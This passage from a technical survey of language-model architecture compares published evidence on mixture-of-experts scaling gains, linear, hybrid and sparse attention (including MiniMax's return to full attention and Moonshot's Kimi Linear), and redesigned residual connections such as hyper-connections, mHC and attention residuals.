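The estimates agree on the direction but differ widely in size. The figures for Ludziejewski and for Tian and colleagues come from applying their published formulas to models that use about 3 percent of their experts per token. The figures for Krajewski and colleagues are the predictions stated in their paper for models with 64 times as many feed-forward parameters as a token uses.

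| Study | Gain at 10^20 FLOP | Gain at larger scale | Growth per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | 2.9 | 3.4 at 10^22 | 9% |
| Tian and colleagues | 4.6 | 7.2 at 10^22 | 26% |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 20 | over 40 beyond 10^25 | about 15% |

In Gundlach's text experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM nearly doubled with each tenfold increase in scale, far faster than any of these gains grew. All the gains exceed the constant factor of two that Gundlach and colleagues took from the literature and used in their account of past progress.

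The twentyfold figure is the least reliable. Krajewski and colleagues used the same hyperparameters in every run, and their fit has an irreducible loss of only 0.47, far below the usual estimates for web text. Tian and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size for each compute budget, then tested their prediction by training a sparse model with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion, both on the same trillion tokens. The final losses were within about 0.01 of each other, although the dense model used seven times as much compute. The sparse model's average score on downstream tasks was slightly higher, at 45.5 against 44.0, but on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, it scored 35.7 against 48.0. The sevenfold figure is therefore well supported for loss at this scale but less certain for ability.

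Clark and colleagues had also found that the gain depends on the test. One of their sparse models, with 110 million active parameters and 32 experts, matched a dense model with 370 million parameters on ordinary validation text, but only one with 284 million on LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage.

Studies also disagree about tuning. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) notes that some teams found dense and sparse models could share hyperparameters, while others found that sparse models need larger batches and lower learning rates. Ludziejewski and colleagues, who are in the second group, found that their 32-expert models did visibly worse when they chose the learning rate without accounting for the number of experts. Reusing hyperparameters from dense models may therefore understate the gain from sparsity.

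We don't yet know whether the gain grows with scale or is large and nearly constant. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) explains theoretically when extra experts mainly change the constants in a scaling law and leave the exponents alone, which would make the gain the same at every scale. A rise of 9 percent per tenfold increase in compute is small enough to be an error in the fitted exponents, but the 26 percent is harder to dismiss. Tian and colleagues left the irreducible loss out of their fits, as Beck and colleagues did for the xLSTM, but leaving it out would hide growth in the gain rather than create it.

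More experts also bring diminishing returns. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that the benefit drops sharply beyond 256 experts, and points out that most scaling studies hold the rest of the model, such as attention, fixed. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), greater sparsity lowered the best achievable loss at all five compute budgets, up to models that leave about 98 percent of expert capacity idle for each token. That result counts only FLOP, but real clusters also have to move tokens between the chips that hold different experts.

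### Equal memory as well as equal compute

A sparse model keeps all its experts in memory, so in a comparison at equal compute it has more total parameters than the dense model. Xuyang Li and colleagues (2025) removed this advantage in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* by matching total parameters as well as compute. They trained nearly 200 models with two billion parameters and over 50 with seven billion.

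Under these terms, more sparsity is no longer always better. At two billion parameters, sparse models beat the dense one only if they used between about 15 and 48 percent of their parameters per token. The best share was about 20 percent at both two and seven billion parameters. The seven-billion-parameter sparse model with that share came close to a dense one trained with 1.8 times the compute.

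It also needed 4.6 times as much text, because each token took less compute. To equalize the text, Li and colleagues trained the sparse models on a smaller dataset several times over. With resources strictly equal, the sparse models still predicted text better than the dense ones, but their advantage on tasks that require facts is doubtful. The seven-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, fell from 32.9 percent to 24.6 percent, about what guessing gives.

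For a developer with fixed hardware, the benefit of sparsity can disappear at scale. Ludziejewski and colleagues calculated the best number of experts for a model that must fit on one 80-gigabyte chip. That number falls from 32 or more at 10^21 FLOP to 8 at 10^23, and at 10^24 a dense model is best. With eight such chips, a model with 16 experts is best even at 10^24.

Large developers have mostly accepted the extra memory that mixture-of-experts models need. Ludziejewski and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max as very large examples. In mid-2025 Tian and colleagues, whose test model was a pilot for Ant Group's Ling 2.0 series, described the design as dominant for efficient scaling. Developers of closed frontier models publish few details of their architectures, so their use of the method is harder to document.

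### How a ladder can reject a good design

Clark and colleagues recommended mixture-of-experts models for every size they had tested. They stated that their coefficients held only for training on 130 billion tokens, and they expected the cutoff to rise with more text. But a laboratory that applied the formula without these caveats could have dropped the design from its plans for large models, even though adding experts had not hurt any model in the study.

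The crossover was an extrapolation from the formula, and for the best router it fell at 700 times the size of the largest model in the fit. A team that sees a gain shrink as its test models get larger can guard against this error by converting the difference in loss into an equivalent difference in compute, and by repeating a few sizes with the amount of training text increased in step with model size. Neither step requires a frontier-scale run, though the second requires choosing hyperparameters separately for each design.

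## Linear and hybrid attention: weaknesses that appear only in large models

Small tests made a good design look worse than it was in the 2022 mixture-of-experts ladder, but they can also hide a weakness. The Chinese company MiniMax described such a case in 2025, when it gave up a form of attention that uses less compute than ordinary attention and had looked as good in its small models. Other developers have since built some of the largest models with public weights on similar designs, so the weakness may lie in MiniMax's version rather than in lower-compute attention generally.

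### What full attention costs

In ordinary, or full, attention, each token compares its query with the keys of all earlier tokens, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) count 2·H·d·N² operations per layer, where N is the number of tokens, H the number of attention heads and d the length of each query and key. Their test model has 41 layers, 64 heads, queries and keys of length 128, and six billion active parameters. By this formula, attention on a text of 4,000 tokens adds about a fifth to the compute that the parameters require. Attention requires as much compute as the parameters at about 18,000 tokens, and 56 times as much at a million.

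Full attention also requires a lot of memory, because a model generating text caches the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them at each step. In the same test model, groups of 16 heads share their keys and values to save space, but the cache still takes about 84 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number. A million tokens would take 84 gigabytes, which is more than an 80-gigabyte chip can hold. Developers want contexts of this length mainly for agents, which read whole code repositories and keep long records of their own work.

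### A memory of fixed size

Linear attention avoids both costs by changing how the model compares queries and keys. Full attention weights the value of token i by exp(q·k_i), where q is the current query and k_i the token's key. The exponential ties the query and key together, so the model has to go back to every key for each new query. Linear attention replaces it with a product φ(q)·φ(k_i), where φ is a function applied to each vector separately. The query then comes out of the sum over tokens, and the rest of the sum is a single matrix S that the model can update as it reads:

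S_t = S_(t-1) + φ(k_t)ᵀ·v_t

To read from this memory, the model multiplies φ(q) by S and divides by a similar running total of the keys. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes a recent example in which each head keeps one 128-by-128 matrix. The matrix is the same size after ten tokens as after ten million, so the computation per token stays constant.

Exact recall suffers because all the stored values share this matrix. Suppose every key has length 1 and φ changes nothing. Multiplying token j's key by S then returns token j's value plus a share of every other token's value, in proportion to how similar that token's key is to token j's. These shares vanish only if the keys are perpendicular, and a 128-dimensional space has room for only 128 perpendicular keys. With more keys than that, values start to interfere with each other. Multiple heads and layers add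 capacity, but the total stays fixed as the text grows.

Newer versions manage the limited space better. With the delta rule, the model looks up what the matrix returns for the new key and writes only the difference from the new value, so the update replaces the old entry instead of adding to it. Gated DeltaNet adds a forgetting factor for each head, and Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), from Moonshot AI, gives each channel within a head its own factor. State-space models such as Mamba derive their updates from the mathematics of dynamical systems, but they also store the past in a fixed-size state. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither family keeps past tokens as separate entries that the model can retrieve. The LSTM and xLSTM have the same limitation.

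A hybrid combines the two kinds of memory, usually by making most layers linear and keeping full attention in the rest. The full-attention layers can still look up any earlier token exactly, while the linear layers save most of the compute and cache.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax's Text-01 and M1 models were hybrids that used full attention in some layers and lightning attention in the others. Lightning attention is an earlier form of linear attention without the delta rule. For M2, released in October 2025, MiniMax returned to full attention in all 62 layers. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explained the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (MiniMax, 2025), published on October 30.

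According to Sun, small hybrids matched full attention on the benchmarks everyone used when the company was developing Text-01, including the MMLU exam and LongBench, a test of long texts. At a larger scale, the hybrid had "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks", in which the model needs the answer to one step before it can look for the next. The team devised proxy tests for this weakness, which take fewer resources to run and should predict performance on the real tasks. They then revised the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention again.

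The post gives no scores for any of this, nor the sizes at which the hybrid matched full attention or fell behind. MiniMax's technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), repeats the claim about multi-hop reasoning but adds no figures for the hybrid. By Sun's account, the team had apparently repaired the one weakness it knew of before it dropped the design for M2. It still didn't know whether the proxy tests would predict real performance at the next scale, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses that nobody had tested for, and Sun writes that it had not run the experiments to find out.

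### Benchmarks too easy to reveal a cost

Later work supports Sun's complaint that the usual benchmarks could not show how much weaker attention harms a model. In *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026) restricted every layer of Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to the first four tokens of the text and the latest 60. Without retraining, the model's average on six standard benchmarks fell only from 72.5 to 71.8, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems for which it has to write out its reasoning, fell from 50.8 to 2.7. A version of the same model converted to linear attention, with a small sliding window, averaged 70.3 on the six benchmarks and scored 0.6 on GSM8K.

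Losing most long-range attention therefore has little effect on scores across the six benchmarks, although MMLU fell by about five points. These results don't show how much a hybrid would lose, because Llama was trained with full attention and then converted with little or no further training. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues also left out hybrids that keep some full-attention layers.

Multi-hop tasks are more sensitive because errors compound across lookups. Suppose a model with full attention finds a fact in its text 99 percent of the time and a hybrid does so 95 percent of the time. On questions that need one lookup, the hybrid is four points worse, which is easy to miss in a noisy benchmark. On questions that need ten successful lookups, the success rates are about 90 and 60 percent.

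A small model usually fails such questions with either kind of attention because it can't do the reasoning between lookups. The hybrid's weakness could therefore be equally large at every size but measurable only once the model is good enough at everything else. In that case, unlike with a gain that shrinks with scale, a small test aimed directly at recall could detect the problem early. Sun's account fits both possibilities.

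In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues at Moonshot (2025) used tests of this kind for KDA. They trained two-layer models to repeat a random sequence backwards, recall the values paired with given keys, and track 64 separate stacks of items. KDA had the highest accuracy as the sequences grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens. Mamba-2, which lets old information fade but has no delta rule, failed all three tasks in their setup.

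### The sliding-window test

MiniMax did publish figures for a different design, sliding-window attention, in which a layer sees only a fixed number of the most recent tokens. Unlike a linear-attention layer, it can retrieve these tokens exactly, but it has no direct access to earlier ones. MiniMax converted models at M2's scale into various hybrids of sliding-window and full attention, then continued pretraining them for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The table includes RULER, a set of synthetic tasks for long texts.

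| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER word extraction, 32K tokens | 99 | 99 |
| RULER word extraction, 128K tokens | 90 | 72 |
| RULER retrieval with several queries, 32K tokens | 99 | 99 |
| RULER retrieval with several queries, 128K tokens | 99 | 93 |
| Translation from material in the prompt | 60 | 45 |

Model size is the same throughout, so the weakness in these figures appears in longer texts, not in larger models. An easy test can hide such a weakness. At 32,000 tokens, both models score too close to perfect for any difference to appear.

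After fine-tuning, the results were more mixed. Full attention led 54.7 to 50.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. On a customer-service test, it led 32.5 to 21.0 in the telecoms version but trailed 62.3 to 67.5 in the retail version. The technical report concludes that the hybrids did significantly worse than full attention on tasks longer than 32,000 tokens and about as well on shorter ones. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, considers the results more nuanced than a simple win for full attention.

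The conversion itself may also have hurt the hybrids. Sun's analysis was that the heads that find earlier text form early in pretraining and hardly change afterwards. If so, the conversion cut some heads off from distant tokens they depended on. A model trained as a hybrid from the start could learn to find earlier text with its full-attention layers. The test is good evidence against converting a finished model in this way, but weak evidence about lightning attention or hybrids in general.

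### Precision and software

MiniMax also had practical reasons for its decision. Sun recalls serious precision problems when the company trained M1 with reinforcement learning, which pretraining had not exposed. Sun says linear attention is far more sensitive to rounding than full attention. One likely reason is that each state builds on the one before, so errors can carry over from token to token. Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty because one program usually generates the model's answers while another calculates the updates. If rounding makes the two programs assign different probabilities to the same answer, the updates are wrong. Zhang and colleagues also warn that such mismatches can make training unstable, and added a statistical correction to limit their effect.

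Ordinary serving software is also designed for models that keep a separate record of each token. Many requests begin with the same text, such as the contents of a code repository, and prefix caching lets a server reuse its earlier work on that text. With full attention, the server can keep the keys and values up to any point and discard the rest. It can't roll back a linear layer's state, so it must have saved a copy at the right position. Speculative decoding, in which a faster method drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, has the same problem when the large model rejects part of a draft.

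In late 2025, the savings from linear attention were hard to realize because many linear designs left chips idle while data arrived from memory, even in training. Sun writes that, in theory, linear attention needs less compute than full attention from a few thousand tokens. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) cites earlier work in which linear attention became faster at about 8,000 tokens.

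Raschka describes these obstacles as limits of the implementation, not of efficient attention itself, and some of them have since shrunk. When Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, Kimi (2026) reported that the company had written prefix caching for KDA and contributed it to vLLM, a widely used serving program. More than 90 percent of the input in Moonshot's coding workloads comes from the cache, and the company charges a tenth as much for cached input as for other input, so a model without prefix caching would be hard to sell. *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party research notes, explains how Kimi Linear's calculation could overflow at low precision and credits a change to KDA's formulas with roughly tenfold better use of the hardware.

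### Sparse attention in M3

MiniMax's next design, the M3 model released in 2026, reduces computation with sparse attention instead. Each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens, but all of them stay in the cache. A small indexer in each layer first compares the current token with all earlier ones, using far fewer heads than the main attention. It divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens and picks the 16 blocks that contain the best matches, always including the current block. The layer then applies ordinary attention to the tokens in those blocks, at most 2,048. A token skipped at one step is still available at the next, whereas linear attention can lose it permanently.

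The indexer's compute still grows with the square of the sequence length, but it is small. Lai and colleagues calculate that at a million tokens the design reduces attention compute 28.4-fold compared with full attention. The measured speed-ups were smaller, 14.2-fold for reading a prompt and 7.6-fold for generating text, because selecting and gathering the blocks also takes time.

Lai and colleagues trained models with 109 billion total parameters on three trillion tokens. A model trained from scratch with sparse attention had nearly the same loss as a full-attention model throughout training. It scored 67.2 on MMLU and 77.5 on RULER at 32,000 tokens, compared with 67.0 and 75.0 for full attention. Another model started with full attention and switched to sparse attention for the last 400 billion tokens. After further training on long texts, it scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, compared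 with 72.0 for full attention, but was two points worse at finding and ranking relevant passages. Lai and colleagues acknowledge a remaining gap in long-context retrieval.

MiniMax says M3 has about 428 billion total and 23 billion active parameters, making it roughly four times the size of the test models. The company therefore still had to extrapolate, but from a much larger test and with a design that keeps every token available.

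### Hybrids that match or beat full attention

*Kimi Linear* appeared on the same day as MiniMax's post and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Zhang and colleagues trained three models, each with 48 billion parameters, three billion of them active, on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. One model used full attention with a compressed cache. The other two were hybrids with three linear layers for every full-attention layer; one hybrid used Gated DeltaNet for its linear layers and the other used KDA. The table gives the models' scores on three short tests before fine-tuning, followed by results on texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

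| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | KDA hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| BBH (hard reasoning) | 71.6 | 70.6 | 72.9 |
| GSM8K | 83.7 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| RULER | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| Frames | 60.5 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| LongBench v2 | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
| Average of eight long-context tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

The KDA hybrid beat full attention on most tests. It also improved faster when the team trained both models on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, the stage where MiniMax had problems. It uses up to 75 percent less cache than full attention and generates text up to six times as fast at a million tokens.

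Tuning probably doesn't explain the result. In a separate series of five model sizes, from 653 million to 1.7 billion active parameters, Zhang and colleagues tuned the hyperparameters for full attention and reused them unchanged for the hybrid, which still needed less compute to reach the same loss. At the smallest size, they also varied the share of linear layers. Three linear layers per full-attention layer gave a validation perplexity of 5.65, better than both full attention alone (5.77) and a ratio of fifteen to one (5.82).

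Some of the scores are still consistent with MiniMax's concern. The KDA hybrid did slightly worse than full attention on Frames, which consists largely of multi-hop questions whose answers draw on several documents, and on LongBench v2, which also tests reasoning over long texts. It did better on RULER, where the tasks are closer to plain retrieval. The hybrid trailed by only one or two points on the first two benchmarks, and there were no repeated runs to show how much of that is noise, so these results are a hint at most. The weakness is clearer in the Gated DeltaNet hybrid, which was slightly ahead of full attention on MMLU-Pro but behind on the long-context average, so a team that tested only short questions could have missed it.

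The comparison was also well below frontier scale. Each of the three models took about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, estimated by the 6·N·D rule with active parameters for N. That is roughly a seventieth of the compute for M2. Moonshot has since used the design at a far larger size. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes Kimi K3 as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear, with 2.8 trillion parameters instead of 48 billion. According to SGLang, a serving-software project, K3 has 69 KDA layers, 24 full-attention layers and 104 billion active parameters.

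Kimi reports that K3 turns compute into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2. That gain also reflects sparser experts, new connections between layers and better data, so linear attention's share is unknown. At release, K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but beat the other models in Kimi's tests. That result makes it hard to argue that hybrids break down at large scale, though a full-attention version of K3 might still have reasoned better over long texts.

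Alibaba's Qwen models and Nvidia's Nemotron models provide similar evidence. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) notes that Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet in its linear layers. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) tested the version with 397 billion total and 17 billion active parameters on hard knowledge questions. It scored 43.0 percent, compared with 39.5 percent for GPT-5.2 and 53.2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

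Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models combine Mamba layers with attention. The smallest has 31.6 billion total parameters and 3.2 billion active ones, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that it is more accurate than other leading public models. The next model, Super, has 120 billion total parameters, according to *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026). *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the same architecture with 550 billion total and 55 billion active parameters. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) presents the architecture mainly as a way to generate text faster and handle contexts of up to a million tokens.

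High scores against other companies' models show that a hybrid can be competitive, but they can't isolate the hybrid's disadvantages, because the models also differ in their data and training. The matched runs in *Kimi Linear* are much better evidence about these, although they come from the design's own developers.

### The position in late 2026

Developers have not settled on one design. Tan and colleagues at Alibaba examined 59 model releases from 14 families up to September 2026 and found that designs had become more varied and hybrids more common. Several recent models combine linear and sparse attention. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, released in November, keeps K3's 69 linear layers but replaces full attention in the other 24 with a sparse version that reads at most 2,048 selected tokens at each step. Raschka lists GLM-5.3-Flash as another model that combines KDA with sparse attention, and *Translating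 KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* describes a sparse indexer in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

A strong model with public weights therefore no longer needs full attention in every layer, which was MiniMax's choice in 2025. Tan and colleagues also compared 11 of the best such models and found that retrieving individual tokens still plays a role in them, so linear layers have so far supplemented exact recall without replacing it.

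## Redesigned residual connections: training that becomes unstable at scale

Kimi K3 also departs from the standard transformer in how its layers connect. Most large language models still use the residual connection that researchers introduced for image networks about a decade ago. K3 and DeepSeek's V4 models each replace it with a different design. DeepSeek's fixes an earlier design that had improved models with up to seven billion parameters but made training unstable in a larger one.

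### What a residual connection does

A layer with a residual connection adds its result to its input instead of replacing the input:

x_(l+1) = x_l + F(x_l)

A transformer layer contains two such steps, one around attention and one around the feed-forward network, and each step counts as a sublayer. Without the first term, the signal would have to pass through every F in turn. If each one shrank it by 10 percent, only about 0.2 percent would remain after 60 sublayers. With the residual connection, writing out all the steps gives

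x_L = x_l + F(x_l) + F(x_(l+1)) + ... + F(x_(L-1))

The vector x_l reaches every later sublayer multiplied by exactly 1, a property called identity mapping. Pre-norm preserves this path, and gradients also travel back along it during training.

Standard residual connections have a drawback: each layer receives the unweighted sum of all earlier outputs, so it can't select which ones to use. The sum also grows with depth, so later layers have to produce larger outputs to have any influence.

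### Several streams instead of one

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, replaced the single running sum with several parallel ones, called streams. Each sublayer takes a weighted sum of the streams as its input and adds its output to every stream with a different weight. A small learned matrix H also mixes the streams with each other:

X_(l+1) = H_l·X_l + (the sublayer's output, weighted for each stream)

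Here X_l holds all the streams. In the main version, the weights also depend on the token. At initialization, these weights make the network behave like an ordinary pre-norm transformer. The sublayers still process a single vector of normal width, so four streams add only about 0.15 percent to the compute of a seven-billion-parameter model.

The ByteDance team trained each model on 500 billion tokens. Using four streams lowered the loss of a dense 1.2-billion-parameter model from 2.811 to 2.781 and raised its average score on downstream tasks from 62.5 to 63.8. At seven billion parameters, the loss fell from 2.581 to 2.559 and the score rose from 70.1 to 71.0. A mixture-of-experts model with seven billion total parameters reached the baseline's loss 1.8 times as fast. A single stream with learned weights did slightly worse than the baseline, so the gain depends on having more than one stream.

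Zhu and colleagues also tested two earlier ways of widening the running sum, AltUp and ResiDual. Both outperformed the ordinary 1.2-billion-parameter model early in training but fell behind it by the end, so they would have looked like improvements in a shorter test.

These experiments gave no sign that larger models might become unstable. The ordinary seven-billion-parameter model had frequent loss spikes, while the one with hyper-connections had none. A team could reasonably have concluded that the new design made training more stable.

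### How small amplifications compound

DeepSeek's researchers tried hyper-connections in a mixture-of-experts model with 27 billion parameters. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the loss and the gradient norm surged unexpectedly at around step 12,000. The researchers traced this to the mixing matrices. Ordinary residual connections carry an early vector to later layers unchanged, whereas hyper-connections multiply it by all the matrices in between, and nothing stops their product from greatly enlarging or shrinking the vector.

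Suppose there are two streams with the same signal, and every H keeps each stream in full and adds a tenth of the other:

| | From stream 1 | From stream 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New stream 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| New stream 2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Each row adds up to 1.1, so the signal grows by 10 percent per sublayer. In a model with 12 layers (24 sublayers), it grows about tenfold. With 30 layers it grows 300-fold, and with 42 layers 3,000-fold. The matrices look equally harmless in all three models, and only the depth differs. If the rows added up to 0.9 instead, the signal would fade just as quickly.

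To measure this in the real model, Xie and colleagues multiplied the matrices together and took the largest row sum of the product, ignoring signs. This gives the worst-case amplification of the forward signal, and the largest column sum gives the same for the corrections travelling backwards. The values peaked at about 3,000. A team could calculate the same product for trained small models of increasing depth and see the growth before it shows up in the loss.

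Removing the mixing would have removed most of the benefit. In a test that added the three learned parts one at a time, the mixing matrix alone lowered the loss by 0.022, while all three together lowered it by 0.027.

Despite the surge, the 27-billion-parameter model with hyper-connections finished training and beat the ordinary model on all eight reported benchmarks, averaging 56.7 against 53.1. HybridNorm never finished training at three billion parameters in the Tencent tests. Hyper-connections still helped at 27 billion parameters, but a developer planning a much deeper and more expensive run would have had good reason to worry about the instability.

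### DeepSeek's repair

The fix, called manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), allows only doubly stochastic mixing matrices, whose entries are zero or positive and whose rows and columns each add up to 1. In the example, the rows would become 0.9 and 0.1, then 0.1 and 0.9. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, so it can't be larger than the largest of them. The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so this limit holds at any depth.

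To get such a matrix, the model makes every entry positive with an exponential, then alternately rescales the rows and columns until each row and each column adds up to 1. Xie and colleagues stop after 20 rounds, which leaves a small error. The worst-case amplification across the whole network was about 1.6, instead of 3,000.

The loss surge disappeared, and the 27-billion-parameter model ended with a loss 0.021 below the baseline's. It averaged 57.6 on the benchmarks and beat unconstrained hyper-connections on seven of the eight. The relative improvement in loss shrank only slightly as models grew from 3 to 9 to 27 billion parameters, which is consistent with a constant gain in compute efficiency.

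The main overhead is memory traffic, which the FLOP count doesn't measure. With four streams, an unoptimized implementation reads about ten times as much data from memory to maintain the residual path as an ordinary transformer does. DeepSeek wrote code that combines operations and recomputes some results instead of storing them, which cut the extra training time to 6.7 percent. A laboratory without that code might find the design slower than the one it replaces.

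The constraint may also give up some of the original design's flexibility, as *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) argues in proposing a different constraint. In the example, this could happen because averaging shrinks any difference between the two streams by a fifth at each sublayer, so less than half a percent remains after 24 sublayers. A trained model can limit this shrinkage if its matrices stay close to the identity, and each sublayer also adds new differences.

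DeepSeek itself replaced conventional residual connections with mHC in its V4 series, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, gives V4 Pro's total parameter count as 1.6 trillion, about 60 times that of the test model. V4 Pro's release is good evidence that training remains manageable at that size, but it can't show how much mHC contributes, because V4 also changed other components, including attention.

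### Attention over earlier layers

Moonshot's Kimi Team took a different approach in *Attention Residuals* (2026). The ordinary residual connection squeezes all earlier layers into one running total, much as an LSTM squeezes all earlier words into one memory. The team applied the same remedy as the transformer, which is to let each sublayer look back and choose. If v_i is the output of sublayer i, and v_0 the token's initial vector, the input to sublayer l is a weighted sum of these with weights

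weight_i = exp(w_l·Norm(v_i)) / Σ_j exp(w_l·Norm(v_j))

Each sublayer has its own learned query vector, w_l. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so each input is a weighted average of earlier outputs. This rules out the kind of compounding that destabilized hyper-connections.

Keeping every earlier output takes a lot of memory and communication when a large model is spread over many chips, so the team also built a block version. It adds up the outputs within each of about eight blocks and attends to the block totals.

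They compared both versions with ordinary residual connections on a model ladder, using hyperparameters chosen for the baseline. They also included a variant of mHC. The table shows how far each design's validation loss fell below the baseline's.

| Active parameters | Baseline loss | Full attention residuals | Block version | mHC variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 194 million | 1.931 | 0.032 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
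| 241 million | 1.895 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| 296 million | 1.829 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.022 |
| 436 million | 1.766 | 0.029 | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| 528 million | 1.719 | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.025 |

By the fitted curves, the baseline would need 1.25 times as much compute to match the block version at about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. The scaling exponents, 0.057 for the baseline and 0.058 for the block version, imply that this multiplier grows by about 4 percent with each tenfold increase in compute, but rounding alone could produce a difference that small. The simplest reading is that the baseline needs about a quarter more compute regardless of scale.

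The team also states that the gap between the full and block versions narrows with scale, to 0.001 at the largest size. The table doesn't support this trend, because the gap was also 0.001 at 241 million parameters and was 0.009 at 436 million. Differences this small are probably noise.

A larger test used the 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear design and 1.4 trillion tokens, about 50 times the compute of the largest run in the ladder. The model with block attention residuals beat the baseline on 14 of 15 benchmarks and tied on the other. Its largest lead was on graduate-level science questions (44.4 against 36.9), and most of the other leads were below two points. The change added less than 4 percent to training time and less than 2 percent to response time. Raschka, in notes also titled *Attention Residuals*, points out that this was a separate experiment and that the released Kimi Linear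 model has ordinary residual connections. Kimi lists attention residuals as one of the two architectural changes K3 is built on.

Another developer has since found a gain with its own implementation. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the block version lowered the loss by about 0.017 in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters and raised scores on school mathematics problems by 4.9 points.

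### Why the Tencent re-test disagreed

Zhao and colleagues got the opposite result for both ideas using a shared recipe. At 1.2 billion parameters, hyper-connections scored 2.0 points below the baseline and attention residuals 6.1 points below. At three billion, attention residuals trailed by 6.7 points, and the hyper-connections run diverged at step 18,300 of 44,000, after its gradient norm had been rising for about 3,000 steps.

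One possible explanation is that both designs need larger models to show a benefit. Zhao and colleagues mention this, and say that hyper-connections first succeeded in a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. They also say that DeepSeek-V3, which is about that size, used the method. Both statements about hyper-connections appear to be wrong, because the largest models in the original paper had about seven billion parameters, and DeepSeek's researchers, in the mHC paper, cite V3 as a model with ordinary residual connections.

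The gains also start at small sizes. Zhu and colleagues found an improvement in a dense model almost exactly the size of Tencent's smaller one, though they trained it on about 20 times as much text. In the Kimi ladder, both attention residuals and the mHC variant helped at 194 million active parameters and 39 billion tokens. A need for scale therefore can't explain the failures at 1.2 billion parameters.

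Differences in implementation explain the hyper-connections result much better. The version that Zhao and colleagues tested keeps one ordinary residual stream and adds a second that holds a running average of sublayer outputs. It has no mixing matrices, because the residual connection in the team's shared code could not access sublayer inputs. The test therefore left out the part that accounted for most of the gain in DeepSeek's experiments. The divergence at three billion parameters doesn't confirm DeepSeek's diagnosis either, since there were no matrices whose effects could compound. Zhao and colleagues attribute the divergence to drift in the running average.

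The attention residuals the Tencent team tested are closer to the original, so the cause of that failure is less certain. One difference, though probably not the main problem, is the starting value of the queries. *Attention Residuals* requires them to start at zero, which gives all earlier outputs equal weight at first and avoids unstable training, while the team used small random values. Those values would have moved the initial weights only a few percent from equality, because the team's formula also divides each score by about 45, the square root of the model's width.

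That division is a more likely cause, because the original formula doesn't have it. With the division, a query has to be 45 times larger to produce the same weights, which could greatly slow the model in learning which layers to use. Another possible error is using the wrong layer output. The original formula uses what each sublayer itself computed, but someone could read "output" as the running total after that sublayer. *Delta Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) describes standard attention residuals in the second way and proposes attending to each sublayer's own change instead. This variant beat both ordinary residual connections and the paper's version of attention residuals in models with 220 million to 7.6 billion parameters.

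The size of the gap also suggests a mistake or a bad mismatch. In the Tencent test, attention residuals had a final loss 0.33 higher than the baseline's, a gap larger than the difference in loss between the smallest and largest baselines in the Kimi ladder. When the Kimi Team removed or replaced parts of its design, including the normalization and the softmax, every variant still had a lower loss than the baseline.

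The Tencent setup doesn't seem to disadvantage changed residual connections in general. Both teams tested DenseFormer, which combines earlier outputs with fixed learned weights, and found it about equal to the baseline. But Tencent used a dense model, while the Kimi and AliceAI tests used mixture-of-experts models, so the rest of the architecture could matter. A rerun in Tencent's code with the original formula and zero starting values would distinguish between these explanations.

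## Optimizers, compute allocation and layer normalization: errors from poor tuning

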